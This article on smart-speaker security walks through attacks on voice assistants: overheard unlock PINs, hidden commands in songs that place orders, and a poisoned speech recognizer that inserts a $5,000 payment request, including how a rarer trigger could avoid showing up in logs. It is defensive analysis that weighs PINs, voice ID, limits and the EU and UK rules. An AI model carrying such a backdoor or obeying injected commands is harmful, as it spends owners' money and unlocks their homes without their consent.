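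A microphone switch prevents attacks only while the microphone is off, and an assistant that can't hear is of little use to its owner, so the switch makes most sense at night or when the house is empty. It should cut the microphone's power or signal, because malicious software can ignore a mute setting that exists only in software. Loynds recounts how researchers opened a first-generation Echo in 2017 and turned it into a listening device with their own software.

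### A visitor and the front door

Suppose a visitor hears the owner unlock the door by voice, including the PIN, and comes back the next day when nobody is home. The visitor could then shout the unlock command and the PIN through the letterbox.

An attacker's command to unlock a door through Alexa fails unless the owner has enabled unlocking in the Alexa app, which Amazon told developers in September 2026 is off by default. The Amazon page doesn't mention a PIN, but eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R10 with Alexa or Google Voice Assistant* says that the owner enters a password and sets a four-digit PIN, which Alexa then asks for before unlocking. When the feature arrived in 2018, three wrong codes disabled it, according to iClarified's *Schlage Smart Locks Gain Amazon Alexa Unlocking* (2018). If unlocking is enabled, a visitor who has heard the right code can still use it.

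It is less clear whether a PIN can unlock a door through Google's assistant. Google says that the Gemini phone app can't unlock a door or complete any other security action that needs a PIN, and that it sends the user to the Google Home app instead. Lock makers disagree about voice control through Google Home. August's *Integrating with Google Home* says that the assistant asks for a PIN and then unlocks the door. Nuki says that voice locking and unlocking stopped working with the switch to Gemini because of the PIN requirement, although its page still lists the commands. Nuki's account fits Google's description of the phone app and is probably more recent. If Nuki is right, the visitor's PIN won't unlock the door by voice in a home that has switched to Gemini.

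August's chief executive told Fortune (2016) that Siri could unlock doors because it was tied to one person's iPhone or Apple Watch, while Alexa was not tied to an individual. A shared display such as HomeView isn't tied to one person either, and Apple's requirements for unlocking doors may have changed since 2016.

An owner can let a visitor in without using a spoken PIN. Google's app lets owners of the Nest x Yale lock manage passcodes and schedule access for guests. Someone who overhears a guest's code can't use it after it expires.

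### A hidden command that places an order

In this case, a song on the television contains a hidden command to buy something, and a hidden "yes" follows a few seconds later.

The owner may have already done most of the setup an attacker needs to order through Alexa. A customer needs an Amazon account, a valid payment method and a device, according to Amazon's *What Do I Need to Place Orders with Alexa?*. Amazon's *Buy Now Ordering* explains that the card from a customer's first order becomes the default and is also enabled for purchases through Alexa. The household can block these purchases by turning off voice purchasing, as Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* describes.

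A voice code would also block the purchase, since the song can't contain a number the attacker doesn't know. But the owner has to turn the code on, according to Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*. This has hardly changed since Fortune (2017) recommended setting a code or blocking purchases completely.

The household can instead accept orders only from recognized voices. This should stop a command in an unknown synthetic voice but might accept a clone of a recognized one. The restriction also doesn't apply to Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video, Alexa skills or Amazon Pay transactions, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. An attacker who sells audiobooks might therefore find it easier to trigger a purchase than one who sells headphones.

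Some owners weaken the voice and code checks by requiring only one of them. Android Central's *How to prevent kids from making purchases on your Amazon Echo devices* describes a setting that asks for the code only when Alexa doesn't recognize the speaker. This is convenient for the owner, but an attacker with a good voice clone then doesn't need the code. If Alexa asked everyone for the code, the attacker would need both the clone and the code.

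Alexa sends the order to the account's default address, so an attacker can profit only if they are the product's seller or are willing to wait by the front door for the parcel. These purchase controls restrict who can buy, but none sets a maximum amount. The risk on Google speakers appears smaller for now, because shopping is not among the main features Google lists for Gemini for Home.

Calls deserve as much attention as purchases because they can cost money or let somebody listen in. A purchase code doesn't stop an attacker from making an Echo command itself to call a number they chose, so a household that never makes calls through its speaker would do better to disable calling.

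### A payment the owner never asked for

The poisoned recognizer is the hardest of the three cases because the owner is really speaking, so the audio passes both speaker recognition and liveness detection. For example, if the owner asks about the weather, the recognizer could add a request to send $5,000, and the language model would prepare the transfer.

Requiring a PIN works better than relying on the owner to say "no", because the same recognizer would process the "no". The recognizer can add a sentence it learned in training, but it can't add the PIN unless the attacker knew it. An owner who asked only about the weather would presumably refuse to give the PIN.

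But suppose the owner had asked to pay the gas bill. The transcript now contains two payments, and the owner expects to be asked for the PIN. If the assistant asks for it once without naming the amounts, the owner approves both payments by giving it. Assistants increasingly accept several actions in one sentence, as Gemini for Home has done since spring 2026, so each risky action needs its own approval. A phone screen that shows "$5,000" and an unfamiliar name would probably stop this version of the attack.

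Permissions can stop an attack without the owner having to notice it. If the payment service accepts voice requests only for recipients the owner has saved, a transfer to anyone else fails whatever the transcript contains. A $200 limit would also block a larger transfer, though an attacker who knew the limit could ask for $190.

The log is unusually useful here because the added words appear in the transcript. In Krčo and colleagues' payment experiment, Whisper-medium also added the payment request to 1.7% of clips of other people. If the rest of the household made 30 requests a day, a strange entry would appear about every two days. The owner's own speech would expose the attack sooner, since 20 requests a day would produce about 19 attempted payments at the measured rate of 93%. Krčo and colleagues note that an attacker might prefer a rule that activates less often, since one transfer is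 enough. In that case, there might be no odd entries in the log until the money had gone.

### Who pays for the extra checks?

People who used voice control for practical tasks argue for fewer checks. ElPell, in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, worried that Gemini's arrival in cars would end voice control of the garage door. Another user in the same discussion rides a motorcycle and wanted to open the garage without stopping to use a phone. Joe, in *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, used to unlock the door by voice and PIN while pulling into the driveway, and found that automatic unlocking by location worked only sometimes.

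A reply to Joe suggested a workaround. Strict rules can prompt workarounds like this, and a household that replaces a PIN with an automation that has no PIN is less safe than before.

For some disabled people, voice may be the only practical way to open the door. Approving a request on a phone requires sight and hands, or assistive software. A spoken PIN is difficult for someone whose speech the assistant often misunderstands, and three misheard attempts could lock that person out.

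The security case for strict defaults is strongest where a mistake is hard to reverse. Tedee, another lock maker, says its lock requires a PIN to unlock by voice through Google Assistant but not to unlock in an app. A stranger giving voice commands could do little harm by controlling the lights but a great deal by unlocking the front door. It therefore seems reasonable to let anyone lock a door or dim a lamp by voice, but to keep strict defaults for unlocking and paying.

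Owners who can't manage the standard check need an alternative of similar strength. In one good option from Google's developer guidance, the assistant asks for a further check only if an electronic key fob is not near the door. A fob requires no speech or screen, and a distant attacker with a laser doesn't have it. A thief could use a stolen fob, as they could a stolen house key.

### What the law requires

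The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" in the same class of important products as smart locks. A maker that fully applies recognized standards can assess such a product itself. Otherwise, the product needs an outside assessment. The Act also covers the maker's remote processing where the product depends on it, which matters for assistants that do most of their processing on servers.

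Under the timetable adopted in 2024, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. Most other duties apply from December 11, 2027. They include providing secure default settings, protection against unauthorized access, security updates and a record of relevant activity, as far as the product's risks call for them. Makers must also protect commands from manipulation the user hasn't authorized.

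The Act's general duties could cover attacks that use lasers, ultrasound or adversarial audio, although it doesn't mention them. Whether those duties require a PIN for a particular action will depend on the maker's risk assessment and the standards. The Act's introductory text mentions data poisoning in connection with high-risk AI systems, which would not normally include a home assistant. The Act sets no specific rule for checking a speech model's training data.

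The United Kingdom's rules for connected products, which took effect on April 29, 2024, are much narrower. They ban universal default passwords, require a contact for reporting security flaws, and make companies state how long they will provide security updates. They don't cover sound, light or training data, so a smart speaker could meet all three requirements and still carry out a command sent through a window.
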